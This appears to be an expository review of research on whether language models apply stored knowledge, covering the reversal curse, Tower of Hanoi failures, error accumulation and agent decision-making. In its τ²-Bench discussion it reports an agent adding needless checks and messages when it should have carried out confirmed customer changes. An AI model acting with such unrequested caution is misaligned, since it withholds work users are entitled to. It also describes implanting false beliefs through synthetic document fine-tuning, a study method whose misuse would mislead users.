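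A model may fail to apply an idea because it lacks something it needs, or because it has what it needs but does not reliably use it. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tried to distinguish these causes with questions about what people in short stories believe. In one story, for example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. One question asks whether she knows the milk is sour, and another asks what she will do next.

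On a set of such stories called SimpleToM, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, correctly answered 99.4% of the questions about mental states but only 28.9% of those about behaviour. Each question had two options, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. On the behaviour questions, the model favoured the wrong answer, perhaps because it predicted what a shopper who knew about the milk would do.

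When the researchers reminded the model of the character's mental state, its score on behaviour rose to 63.2%. The model could already answer questions about mental states almost perfectly, so the reminder added little that it couldn't have worked out. This suggests that much of the failure came from using knowledge unreliably. But 63.2% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Giving the model worked examples instead raised its score on behaviour to 66.0%, but lowered its score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues also warn that an improvement doesn't prove that the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that a lasting failure doesn't prove that it lacked the capacity.

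A result from a newer model supports the same conclusion. *Think Fast* (2026) measured what models can do without writing out any reasoning, and included a version of the Sally-Anne test, in which one character moves an object while another is away. GPT-5.4 had a normalised accuracy of 21.9% on this test. Repeating the question raised its accuracy to about 42%, although this added no information. But repeating the question made the same model worse on a task about decoding hidden messages.

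A tester could run a similar check for potemkins by putting the model's own correct definition before each task. If the errors disappeared, the model could use the concept but hadn't reliably done so without the reminder. If they remained, the cause would be difficulty applying the definition or other demands of the task.

### Storing a fact, finding it and using it

In the SimpleToM experiment, the story contained the facts the model needed. When facts are stored in its weights, the model also has to retrieve them before it can use them. It is also hard to know whether a model trained on the internet has worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data. For example, the statement that a politician was born in an even year may have appeared on a web page.

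Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by training small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject, an employer and the employer's city. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996 and studied communications. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about some of these people and tested them on the others, whose biographies were in the training data but who were not in any of the training questions.

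Storing a fact did not guarantee that a model could find it. The models correctly answered only 9.7% of simple questions about the new people when each person had a single biography, but more than 96.6% when each had five, with different wording and sentence order. Allen-Zhu and Li explain that varied biographies tie each fact more closely to the person's name. With only one version, the fact may be tied to the sentences that happened to come before it.

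Models had trouble using even the facts they could recall. A model could give Anya's full date of birth but fail when asked for only the year. In training, the year had always come after the month and day, and the model seemed unable to give the year without writing those first.

In the simplest test, models had to answer whether a person was born in an even-numbered month. They could give people's birth months almost perfectly, so they only had to learn which of the twelve months are even. After training on questions about 10,000 people, or more than 800 for each birth month, a model answered correctly for 75.9% of new people, compared with 50% for guessing. When it wrote down the month first, it answered correctly for 94.2%.

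The remaining errors show where the difficulty lay. The model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. If it always judged a correct month correctly, and guessed when it had the wrong one, it would score:

91.0% + (9.0% × 50%) = 95.5%

This is close to the 94.2% that the researchers measured. So the model had learned which months are even and could apply that knowledge to a month in the text. It did badly when it had to retrieve a month from its weights and use it without writing it down.

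The gap was larger for harder comparisons. The researchers gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had studied the luckier subject. After training on 50,000 people, a model was right 53.9% of the time when answering directly, barely better than guessing. When it wrote down both subjects first, it was right 99.6% of the time. Training it to write the facts first hardly improved its direct answers.

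The difficulty was specific to facts stored in the weights. GPT-4 could say whether the sum of two small numbers in its context was even without writing out the sum. But when Allen-Zhu and Li asked it which of two celebrities born between 1900 and 1950 was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time, although it could give their birth dates 99% of the time. For people born between 1900 and 1910, it was right only 52.3% of the time. The researchers suggest the training data contained fewer examples of these people, but birth dates within one decade are also closer together, which may make them harder to compare.

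This is almost exactly Ryle's case of the person who could recite a table of road distances but not use it. But people also depend on order and on intermediate steps. Many can name the letter before "q" only by reciting part of the alphabet, and someone asked whether a friend was born in an even month will probably think of the month first. A model that writes "October" before answering may be writing out the same step that a person takes silently.

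These results also matter less in practice than they once did. Allen-Zhu and Li found in May 2024 that GPT-4 and Llama-3 still failed on such questions when they answered directly. Reasoning models, which became common after that, can usually state the fact first in their chain of thought. The experiments still show a limit on what the models could do in a single step, but they no longer show that a system built on such a model can't use what it has stored.

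### The reversal curse

People who learn that Anya Forger was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton can often name her when they hear the date and place, but the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies almost never could. Even when a question listed all six facts about a person and asked only for the first name, accuracy was close to zero, unless the training biographies had put some of the facts before the name. Larger models and more varied biographies did not help.

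Berglund, Tong and colleagues found the same thing independently in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). Models trained on invented statements of the form "A is B" could not complete the reverse, "B is A". They also tested GPT-4 on facts about real people. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, but when given her name, it usually failed to name her son. Texts mention the actor far more often than his mother, and usually name him before her.

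The training objective explains much of this. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains that the sentence "A is B" trains a model to predict B from A but does not directly train it to predict A from B. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a stronger result for a highly simplified model, in which one block of weights holds the links from A to B and another would have to hold those from B to A. Training only on forward statements leaves the second block at zero, so when the model is asked for A given B, it scores the right answer no higher than the wrong ones. The proof does not cover full-sized models trained on text that often contains both directions.

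Allen-Zhu and Li also tested GPT-4 on *Pride and Prejudice*, which it had probably seen many times. Given a sentence from the novel, it produced the next sentence 65.9% of the time but the previous one only 0.8% of the time. Many people who know a poem by heart would also do much better forwards than backwards. With the Bible, GPT-4 could get round the problem by writing down the verse's number, subtracting one, and then reciting the verse with that number. The limit therefore applies to direct recall, and a model can sometimes avoid it by writing intermediate steps.

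Researchers can remove much of the failure by changing the training, for example by hiding words in the middle of a text and training the model to restore them. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this worked only if the training made the model predict the A in "A is B". They found little sign that the models stored a single fact that worked in both directions. The models seemed to store "A is B" and "B is A" separately.

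On an ability-based account, a model that answers both the forward and reverse questions has repaired a gap in its understanding. On a model-based account, it may have learned two facts where a person would see one. The difference could also show up in the model's behaviour, since correcting only the forward fact might leave the reverse one wrong.

### Two facts in a row

Some questions require two stored facts. To name the country where a novel's author was born, a model has to recall the author and then the author's birthplace. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2022), Press, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3 models questions like this. When a model could answer both parts separately, it still failed on the whole question about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more individual facts but were not much better at combining the ones they knew. The models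 failed less often when they wrote out the steps.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025) that, in later experiments with invented facts, models could not combine two newly learned facts without writing out the first answer. They sometimes succeeded when one fact was new and the other was an ordinary fact from pretraining. So models can sometimes use one stored fact to find another, and how they learned the facts seems to matter, as it did for the invented biographies.

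Newer models can follow longer chains. *Think Fast* reports that the best ones reliably track data over five or six steps without written reasoning, a large advance on GPT-4o, whose normalised accuracy on the study's look-up task was 43.8%. But such results are evidence about the use of stored knowledge only when the links come from the model's weights. If all the links are in the prompt, the task tests the kind of reasoning that even GPT-4 did fairly well. Whether a model's answers are right is also a separate question from how it links two recalled facts internally.

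### Does a changed fact spread to its consequences?

Suppose an engineer changes a model so that it says the Louvre is in Rome. If the model has learned the new fact, it should also say that the Louvre is in Italy, and that a visitor from Paris would need to travel to see it. Some editing methods make small, targeted changes to a model's weights to replace one fact with another. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues tested such methods on about 5,000 edits. The methods often changed the answer to the direct question but not the answers that should have followed from it. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than any of them.

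The editing methods were crude, so this may be weaker evidence that the models were reciting than it looks. A person whose memory of one sentence had somehow changed might also give inconsistent answers. Synthetic document fine-tuning, a newer method, is closer to ordinary learning. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take a false fact for granted, and engineers train the target model on them.

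In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models "believe" facts implanted in this way. They checked whether a fact affected the model's answers to related questions, whether those answers survived challenges, and whether the model's internal activations resembled those for facts it learned normally. Implanted facts often passed these tests, and even affected rough numerical estimates several steps removed from the fact itself. Facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world did less well. Models abandoned them more easily, and the internal activations differed from those for ordinary facts.

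Before this training, a Llama model rated the documents in most subject areas as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that carried an explicit warning, yet training on them still changed its answers. This complicates any claim that the models had thought the matter through. A person who spots a fake newspaper article has a reason to discount it, but the training changed the model's weights whether or not the model could detect the fakes.

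*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared facts in the weights with facts in the context. The researchers trained a model to treat anything in a special part of its prompt as true. This worked better than stating the false fact to the original model. But under repeated push-back, the trained model gave the fact up more easily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. Facts in the context seem easier to combine with other facts, as Cohen and colleagues also found, while facts trained into the weights seem harder to make the model give up.

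This could cause problems for a shop. If its agent learned in training that 30 days is the usual limit, it may follow a new policy in the context in its first answer but stop following it after a customer has objected several times. This is a prediction, since the experiments concerned false facts about the world, but a tester could easily check it.

### Facts that nobody stated

The best evidence that models do more than repeat stored text is that they can work out facts their training text did not contain. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that gave the distances between several real cities and a city identified only by a code number. None of the documents named that city. Afterwards, the models could often say that it was Paris and answer other questions about it, without writing out any reasoning or having the distances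 in the prompt.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model only on pairs of numbers, x and f(x). The model could often write a definition of f and compute x from f(x). Its ability to compute x is surprising given the reversal curse, because the training had gone in only one direction. The model may have already learned the function and its inverse in pretraining, and only had to connect them with a new name. A person's birthday is arbitrary, so no existing knowledge could help the model get from the date back to the name.

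Treutlein and colleagues found that this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complex patterns. Their results still refute the claim that a model can get from its weights only what some training document stated. But they don't show that models usually combine what they have learned, and the invented biographies show that a small model can do this very badly.

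In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimated how much each of about 5 million pretraining documents had influenced particular answers from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. For questions such as which mountain is the highest in a region, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and answers to different questions relied on different documents.

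For simple mathematical questions, by contrast, such as finding the slope of a line through two points, the answers rarely appeared in the influential documents. Those documents often showed how to do the calculation, in a formula or a piece of code, and the same ones tended to influence the models' answers to many questions of the same type with different numbers. This is consistent with the models having learned a procedure from examples and used it on new numbers, and is hard to explain if they were only looking up stored answers.

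The estimates are approximate, though, and the documents were only a sample of the training data, so an answer could have appeared in a document outside the sample. The tasks were also easy, with few steps. A model that has learned the method for finding a slope may still make mistakes in a fifty-step procedure, even if it can state every step.

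## Can models carry out a procedure that they can state?

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs, the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure works for any number of discs:

1. Move every disc except the largest to the middle peg.
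2. Move the largest disc to the third peg.
3. Move the other discs on top of it.

Steps 1 and 3 use the same procedure on a smaller stack, so three lines are enough to state it. Carrying it out takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs, which is 31 for 5 discs, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10.

### The Apple study

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers on a line swap sides by sliding into an empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks.

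The researchers mainly compared reasoning models with similar models that don't use long chains of thought. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both modes and paired DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts by each model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the attempt a failure.

On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but past a certain size every model's success rate fell to nearly zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' success rate began to collapse at 7 or 8 discs. Near that point they started writing shorter chains of thought, although they were well below their length limit.

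Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution procedure to the prompt as pseudocode (a plain-language outline of a program). The models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers had expected following a procedure to take much less work than devising one, and they concluded that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps.

The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode determines every move. Some critics suggested that providing it made no difference because the models already knew this famous procedure. The researchers replied that pseudocode didn't help with Checker Jumping either. But the Checker Jumping pseudocode only says to try each possible move and go back after a dead end, so a model that followed it perfectly would still have to search for the solution. That result is therefore poor evidence about whether models can carry out a procedure they are given. The Tower of Hanoi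 result is better evidence, and it doesn't matter much whether the models already knew the procedure, since they failed to carry it out.

### Were the puzzles fair?

Lawsen (2025) wrote the most widely shared reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, largely with Claude Opus. The Decoder reports that he meant it as a joke and that it contains many mistakes, but some of its objections are still worth checking.

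Lawsen argued that long solutions run into limits on how much a model can write. At about 10 tokens a move, the 32,767 moves for 15 discs would take some 328,000 tokens, but models in the Apple study could write at most 64,000. This objection holds for 15 discs, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped puzzles with more than 12. But 8 discs need only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepted that the collapse came well before the limit, and suggested that models cut their answers short by choice. He quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long". The Apple researchers reply that the models usually made an illegal move long before the end, around move 40 or 50 with 8 discs and within about the first 100 moves with 10, which stopping early can't explain.

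His objection to River Crossing is stronger. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the study counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues now consider only smaller puzzles, and say that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, attempting each size 10 times. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle has a simple solution, in which two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and the pattern repeats until everyone is across, after 197 crossings. The result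 shows that the model could repeat a short pattern many times, but it is weaker evidence of planning.

The Tower of Hanoi remained difficult even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached, so that no answer had to be long. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed consistently from about 8 discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and began to struggle at 4 discs, often moving discs back and forth legally without getting closer to the solution.

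All these models are from 2025 or earlier. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI blames the Apple results on a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no test results to support this, and Bubeck says it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, thinks the Apple study found the limit of how many steps a model's training had prepared it to follow. In his view, newer models seem to have pushed this limit further, but most of the time probably without learning the procedure.

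### How small errors add up

If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one mistake is enough to fail, its chance of completing n moves is pⁿ. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. For the Tower of Hanoi, the chances are:

| Accuracy per move | 5 discs (31 moves) | 8 discs (255 moves) | 10 discs (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
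| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would usually solve the Tower of Hanoi with 5 discs and almost never with 10. It would understand the procedure equally well in both cases, so a sharp drop in the success rate does not by itself show that a model no longer understands it.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. In its test, models had to write the first moves of a 10-disc puzzle whose discs had scrambled labels, so that they couldn't recite a memorised solution. The prompt gave a rule for choosing the disc: write the number of the move in binary and find the last 1. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disc moves. Accuracy fell with length as the paper's mathematical model of small, accumulating errors predicts, and the paper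 concludes that the models' reasoning had not failed.

A constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results so well. If a model typically makes its first mistake around move 40, it is wrong on roughly 1 move in 40. It should then solve the 5-disc puzzle only about 46% of the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. The same model got past 100 moves with 10 discs but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 discs begins with the entire solution for 10, so someone following the procedure would have no more trouble with those moves in the larger puzzle. Unless this was chance, the size of the puzzle affected the model's accuracy on moves that are the same in both.

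The random choice of tokens does not explain the failures either. When the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most probable token, its accuracy still collapsed at 8 discs. With the usual random choice, it solved 18.2% of the 8-disc puzzles, and its accuracy collapsed at 9 discs.

### What if the model already has the plan?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to measure execution separately from planning, or deciding what steps to take and in what order. Their prompts contained a dictionary that gave each five-letter English word in it a value between −99 and 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −5, the total goes from 0 to 12 and then to 7.

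Most of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were almost always right on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting all of the first 15 turns right. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the chance would have been 86%.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so the longer context alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors lowered it further. They suggest that errors lead to more errors because training rewards a model for predicting a likely continuation of its context, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

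Larger models could go on for longer without a mistake, but earlier errors affected them no less than smaller models. Earlier errors did not affect reasoning models, which could also carry out far more steps in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without a chain of thought, while DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Qwen3-32B had not lost its knowledge of addition by turn 15, so a model can fail to carry out a procedure while still having the knowledge it needs. But it is strange for a system that understands the task to make more errors because of its earlier ones. People often get better at a task with practice, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and someone who notices several mistakes in a column of figures has a reason to check the next figure more carefully.

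Small improvements in accuracy also make a large difference on long tasks. Sinha and colleagues calculate the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends this tenfold, to about 693 steps, but a short test would barely show the difference.

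### A million moves without a mistake

The Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone would need to get about 99.99993% of its moves right to have an even chance of finishing. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) avoided this requirement with a system called MAKER. In each call, the software gives a language model one move to work out and only the information needed for that move. It repeats the call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes. It also discards badly formatted answers, because formatting mistakes are often a sign of others.

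Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins the vote with probability:

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99% and k is 4, the vote produces a wrong move about once in 96 million. A run of 1,048,575 moves would then succeed about 99% of the time. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, and voting makes errors more likely wherever a model usually gives the wrong answer.

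MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error using relatively small, non-reasoning models, which shows that single moves were well within their ability. MAKER's success also helps explain why splitting up the puzzle didn't help Gemini 2.5 Pro, since Dellibarda Varela and colleagues accepted one answer at each stage, and any mistake ended the attempt. But in MAKER, software sets where each step starts and ends, carries the position forward and counts the votes, so no single model follows the procedure from beginning to end. Meyerson and colleagues leave open what such results imply about whether a model is "thinking".

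### Would people need pencil and paper?

Shojaee and colleagues did not compare the models with people. A person who understands the Tower of Hanoi would probably also make mistakes if she had to dictate 1,023 moves with her eyes closed, since she can normally see where every disc is. The models' answers listed only which disc moved and between which pegs, and Lawsen says that for large puzzles they usually gave this list without first writing out the positions between moves. Similarly, most people who can explain long multiplication can't multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, and we attribute this to their limited memory.

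However, the models could have used their output like paper and written down the position of the discs after every move, at least for 8 discs. Someone who knows how to do long multiplication usually knows when she needs to write things down, but the models' chains of thought got shorter just when more writing might have helped. The Decoder reports that Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sees this as good judgement because the models were avoiding thousands of error-prone steps. That is plausible for 15 discs but less so for 8, where the complete answer would have fitted on a few pages and the models gave a wrong one instead of saying that they might lose track.

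### What happens when the rules change?

A model may also carry out a familiar procedure well because its training text contains many examples of the results. Researchers can check for this by changing a rule. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues included addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 47 and 36 in base 9:

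1. Add 7 and 6 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four. Write 4 and carry 1.
2. Add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8.
3. The answer is 84, whereas in base 10 it would be 83.

GPT-4 was almost perfect at adding two-digit numbers in base 10, but did much worse in base 9. Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure that children learn at school, except that a column carries at nine instead of ten. The drop shows that much of GPT-4's success in base 10 depended on familiarity, but not that it was merely reciting sums, since many people would do worse in base 9 too.

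Newer tests often use rules a model can't have seen before, such as the random word values in the running-total task. *TempoBench* (Holzer, Fishell and colleagues, 2025) uses a large collection of abstract machines. Each machine has a set of states and several yes-or-no inputs, and its rules determine the output and the next state. The prompt gives a model all the rules and a series of inputs, and the model must work out what the machine does at each step. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.0% of the steps right. In the revised version of the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model, got 82.6%, though answers the scoring program could not read counted as wrong.

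These results are good evidence that models can follow unfamiliar rules. But to work in base 9, GPT-4 had to override a habit of using base 10, and the rules of an invented machine don't conflict with any such habit. A refund agent whose limit changes from 30 days to 14 is more like GPT-4 working in base 9, so success with invented machines doesn't guarantee that the agent will use the new limit.

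### Can a model explain the result?

*TempoBench* also tests whether models can identify which inputs were necessary for a particular output. In one example, a program manages proposed changes to software. On the first day, a change passes its tests and a reviewer approves it, so the program sends it to the review stage. Both inputs were necessary. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves the change, but the program can only merge it from the review stage, so neither of that day's inputs makes any difference.

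Models did much worse at identifying which inputs mattered than at simulating the machines. On steps where at least one input mattered, DeepSeek-R1 identified the right inputs only 32.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 32.8%. DeepSeek-R1's score rises to 69.8% when it also covers steps where no input mattered. Including inputs that made no difference accounted for over 94% of the errors by models without extended reasoning and 75 to 84% of those by reasoning models.

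A refund agent could make the same mistake. It might correctly refuse a refund but say it did so because the program had been opened and was 17 days old. The limit is 30 days, so the 17 days played no part in the decision, but the customer might conclude that she should have returned the program sooner.

Holzer and colleagues take the gap to show that simulating a system and working out the causes of its behaviour are different abilities, but part of the gap could come from accumulated errors. A model may need to simulate what would have happened with other inputs to find out which inputs were necessary, and a run of three steps with two inputs at each step has 63 alternatives. However, random slips would presumably make models leave out necessary inputs fairly often, and the models rarely did so. This pattern is better evidence of a specific weakness than the low scores alone.

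Training can partly reduce the weakness. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored zero on both tasks. After training on *TempoBench* problems and general instructions, it simulated 64.7% of steps correctly and identified the necessary inputs on 15.2% of the steps where some input mattered. However, training on general instructions and programming data, with no *TempoBench* problems, raised the score for identifying inputs to 13.3%, so most of that gain may not have come from practice at finding causes.

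### Does handing the steps to a computer count?

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, instead of listing the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials. A code interpreter, software that runs such programs, could then print all 32,767 moves without a mistake. Chan asks why anyone should judge a model without a code interpreter when ordinary chatbots already come with one.

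Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to test reasoning. They compare a model that has a code interpreter to a student who uses software in an exam on integration, and cite the Chinese room to show how someone could use tools effectively without understanding the problem. Citing the Chinese room could undermine their own test, because the man in Searle's room carries out every step himself and never makes a mistake. If Searle's argument works, listing 1,023 correct moves by hand wouldn't show understanding either.

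A model that writes a program for a procedure is applying its knowledge of that procedure, even though the interpreter carries out the steps, because the model has turned a general rule into exact instructions that work for any number of discs or days. An agent that only reports the result of its engineers' code isn't applying the rule. In some ways, writing the program is better evidence of understanding than a long list of moves, which someone could produce without seeing why the procedure works.

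But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the model may only be reproducing a program from its training text. A tester could change the puzzle so that discs can move only between neighbouring pegs. Solving it with n discs then takes 3ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs take 26 moves instead of 7. With three discs, the usual program would break the new rule on its first move, which takes the smallest disc straight from the first peg to the third. A model that rewrote the program correctly would show that it can adapt the procedure, though a less familiar variation would be a stronger test.

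Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call it reasoning. A code interpreter can provide this reliability only for steps that someone can specify exactly. Code can count the 17 days since delivery and compare them with the limit, but it can't determine whether a torn outer sleeve means the customer has opened the program unless someone has already written a rule for torn sleeves.

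## When an agent reads the facts correctly, does it act on them?

Suppose the shop adds a rule that a torn outer sleeve doesn't count as opening the program. A customer writes that the sleeve tore in the post but the seal is intact, and the refund agent refuses the refund. The refusal alone doesn't show whether the agent took the seal to be broken or registered that it was intact and chose the wrong action anyway. Several recent studies try to tell such mistakes apart by testing both what a model can report about a situation and what it does.

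### Separate questions about the facts and the action

*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 18 systems on 19,663 states, each a snapshot of an agent partway through a task. A state contains the goal, the agent's earlier actions and their results, any rules that apply, and every action the agent could take next. Most states come from three text-based simulators, where an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it in a cupboard. Others come from the airline and shop tasks in *τ²-Bench*, and from web browsing, tool use and programming tasks.

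For each state, the researchers asked a system to choose the next action and to answer factual questions, such as whether the last action had succeeded, what the agent was carrying, or whether a policy allowed a certain action. The system answered each question without seeing its other answers. The researchers counted a state as read correctly only if all the factual answers were right, and an action as correct if it was in a set of acceptable actions.

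Seventeen of the systems choose in a single pass, without writing any reasoning. Fourteen of these are "System One models", which take a state and a list of options and return a probability for each option. The other three are ordinary language models that the researchers ran in a similar way. Only OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol is a reasoning model, so its results are the most relevant to agents that reason before they act. They fell into four groups:

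| GPT-6.1 Sol | Right action | Wrong action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4% | 9.9% | 94.3% |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| Total | 88.4% | 11.6% | 100% |

An agent can get a fact wrong and still choose the right action without guessing, if the decision doesn't depend on that fact. For example, a refund agent could misread the delivery date and still correctly refuse a refund for opened software, which isn't refundable whatever the date.

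### Do 85% of errors follow correct reading?

Li and colleagues conclude that most wrong actions follow correct reading. For GPT-6.1 Sol the share is 9.9 out of 11.6, or 85%, which makes it sound as though reading the facts did the model little good. But the model read 94.3% of the states correctly. If reading had no effect on its actions, its errors would fall evenly across the states, and about 94% of them would follow correct reading. The actual share is lower than that. Comparing the error rates makes this clearer:

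- after correct reading: 9.9 / 94.3 = 10.5%
- after misreading at least one fact: 1.7 / 5.7 = 29.8%

GPT-6.1 Sol was therefore almost three times as likely to act wrongly when it had misread something as when it had read everything correctly. In 0.8% of the states, it failed to answer at least one question, and the missing answers counted as wrong. Even if it acted wrongly in all of these states, leaving them out would only lower the rate of wrong actions after a misreading to about 18%.

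The same correction applies to the study's finding that more accurate systems make a larger share of their errors after reading the state correctly. Among the single-pass systems that chose the right action more than half the time, this share ranged from 49% for Kev-9B to 81% for Gemma-4-31B. But Gemma-4-31B also read 89% of the states correctly, compared with 60% for Kev-9B, so it had fewer chances to make an error after a misreading.

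The difference in error rates doesn't prove that misreading caused the wrong actions, since a confusing state could lead to both. Another experiment shows more clearly that the choices of JEV, a commercial System One model, depended on what it had read. In household tasks that required an earlier observation, its accuracy fell from 87.2% to 13.7% when the researchers deleted its earlier actions and their results.

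When GPT-6.1 Sol read the facts correctly but chose an action that was marked wrong, that action was often as good as the accepted one. In the simulators, the researchers could calculate exactly how each action would affect the rest of the task. The two actions were equally good in 34% of these cases in the first simulator, 64% in the second and 96% in the third.

In the *τ²-Bench* tasks, the model was often more cautious than the benchmark required. When the accepted next step was a tool call, usually to make a change the customer had just confirmed, the model messaged the customer instead in 16.7% of cases and looked up a record again in another 5.3%. These choices account for 80% of its errors on those tasks. The extra checks might annoy customers, but they don't show that the model failed to understand the policy. The true rate of reading the facts correctly but acting wrongly must therefore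 be below 10%, perhaps well below.

The single-pass systems' errors are harder to dismiss as noise or bad labels. The 14 most capable of these systems all read every fact correctly but chose a wrong action on the same 141 states. We would expect no such states by chance. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly on 40% of them. Something about these states makes them difficult for very different systems.

### Did the questions cover everything that mattered?

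An agent can answer every factual question correctly and still have misread a fact that nobody asked about. Suppose a tester asks a refund agent only about the product type and delivery date. The correct answers are the same for two photo-editing programs that arrived on the same day, even if one is sealed and the other is open. If the agent mistakes the open one for sealed and refunds it, the tester might wrongly conclude that it read the facts correctly but chose badly.

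Li and colleagues describe when a set of questions is good enough to rule this out. Take all the states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ that share the same correct answers, and let G(s) be the set of right actions in state s. The answers can settle what to do only if at least one action is right in every one of these states:

G(s₁) ∩ G(s₂) ∩ … ∩ G(sₙ) ≠ ∅

The two photo-editing programs fail this condition, because no decision is right for both. Most of the benchmark's states are not guaranteed to meet it, so the researchers also generated 1,200 states that do.

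### Combining facts from a long history

Each of the generated states has a numbered list of four rules and a default action, and the system must apply the first rule whose condition holds. The history establishes eight facts. Four of them determine which rule applies, and the other four are distractions that suggest some other plausible action. Li and colleagues asked about all four of the relevant facts. They then compared how often a system chose the right action from the history, from the history with its own factual answers added at the end, and from a list of the eight facts without the history:

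| System | History | History and its own answers | Facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79.1% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.7% | 95.5% | 99.4% |
| SimpleJev-27B | 55.1% | 82.7% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 93.1% | 100% |

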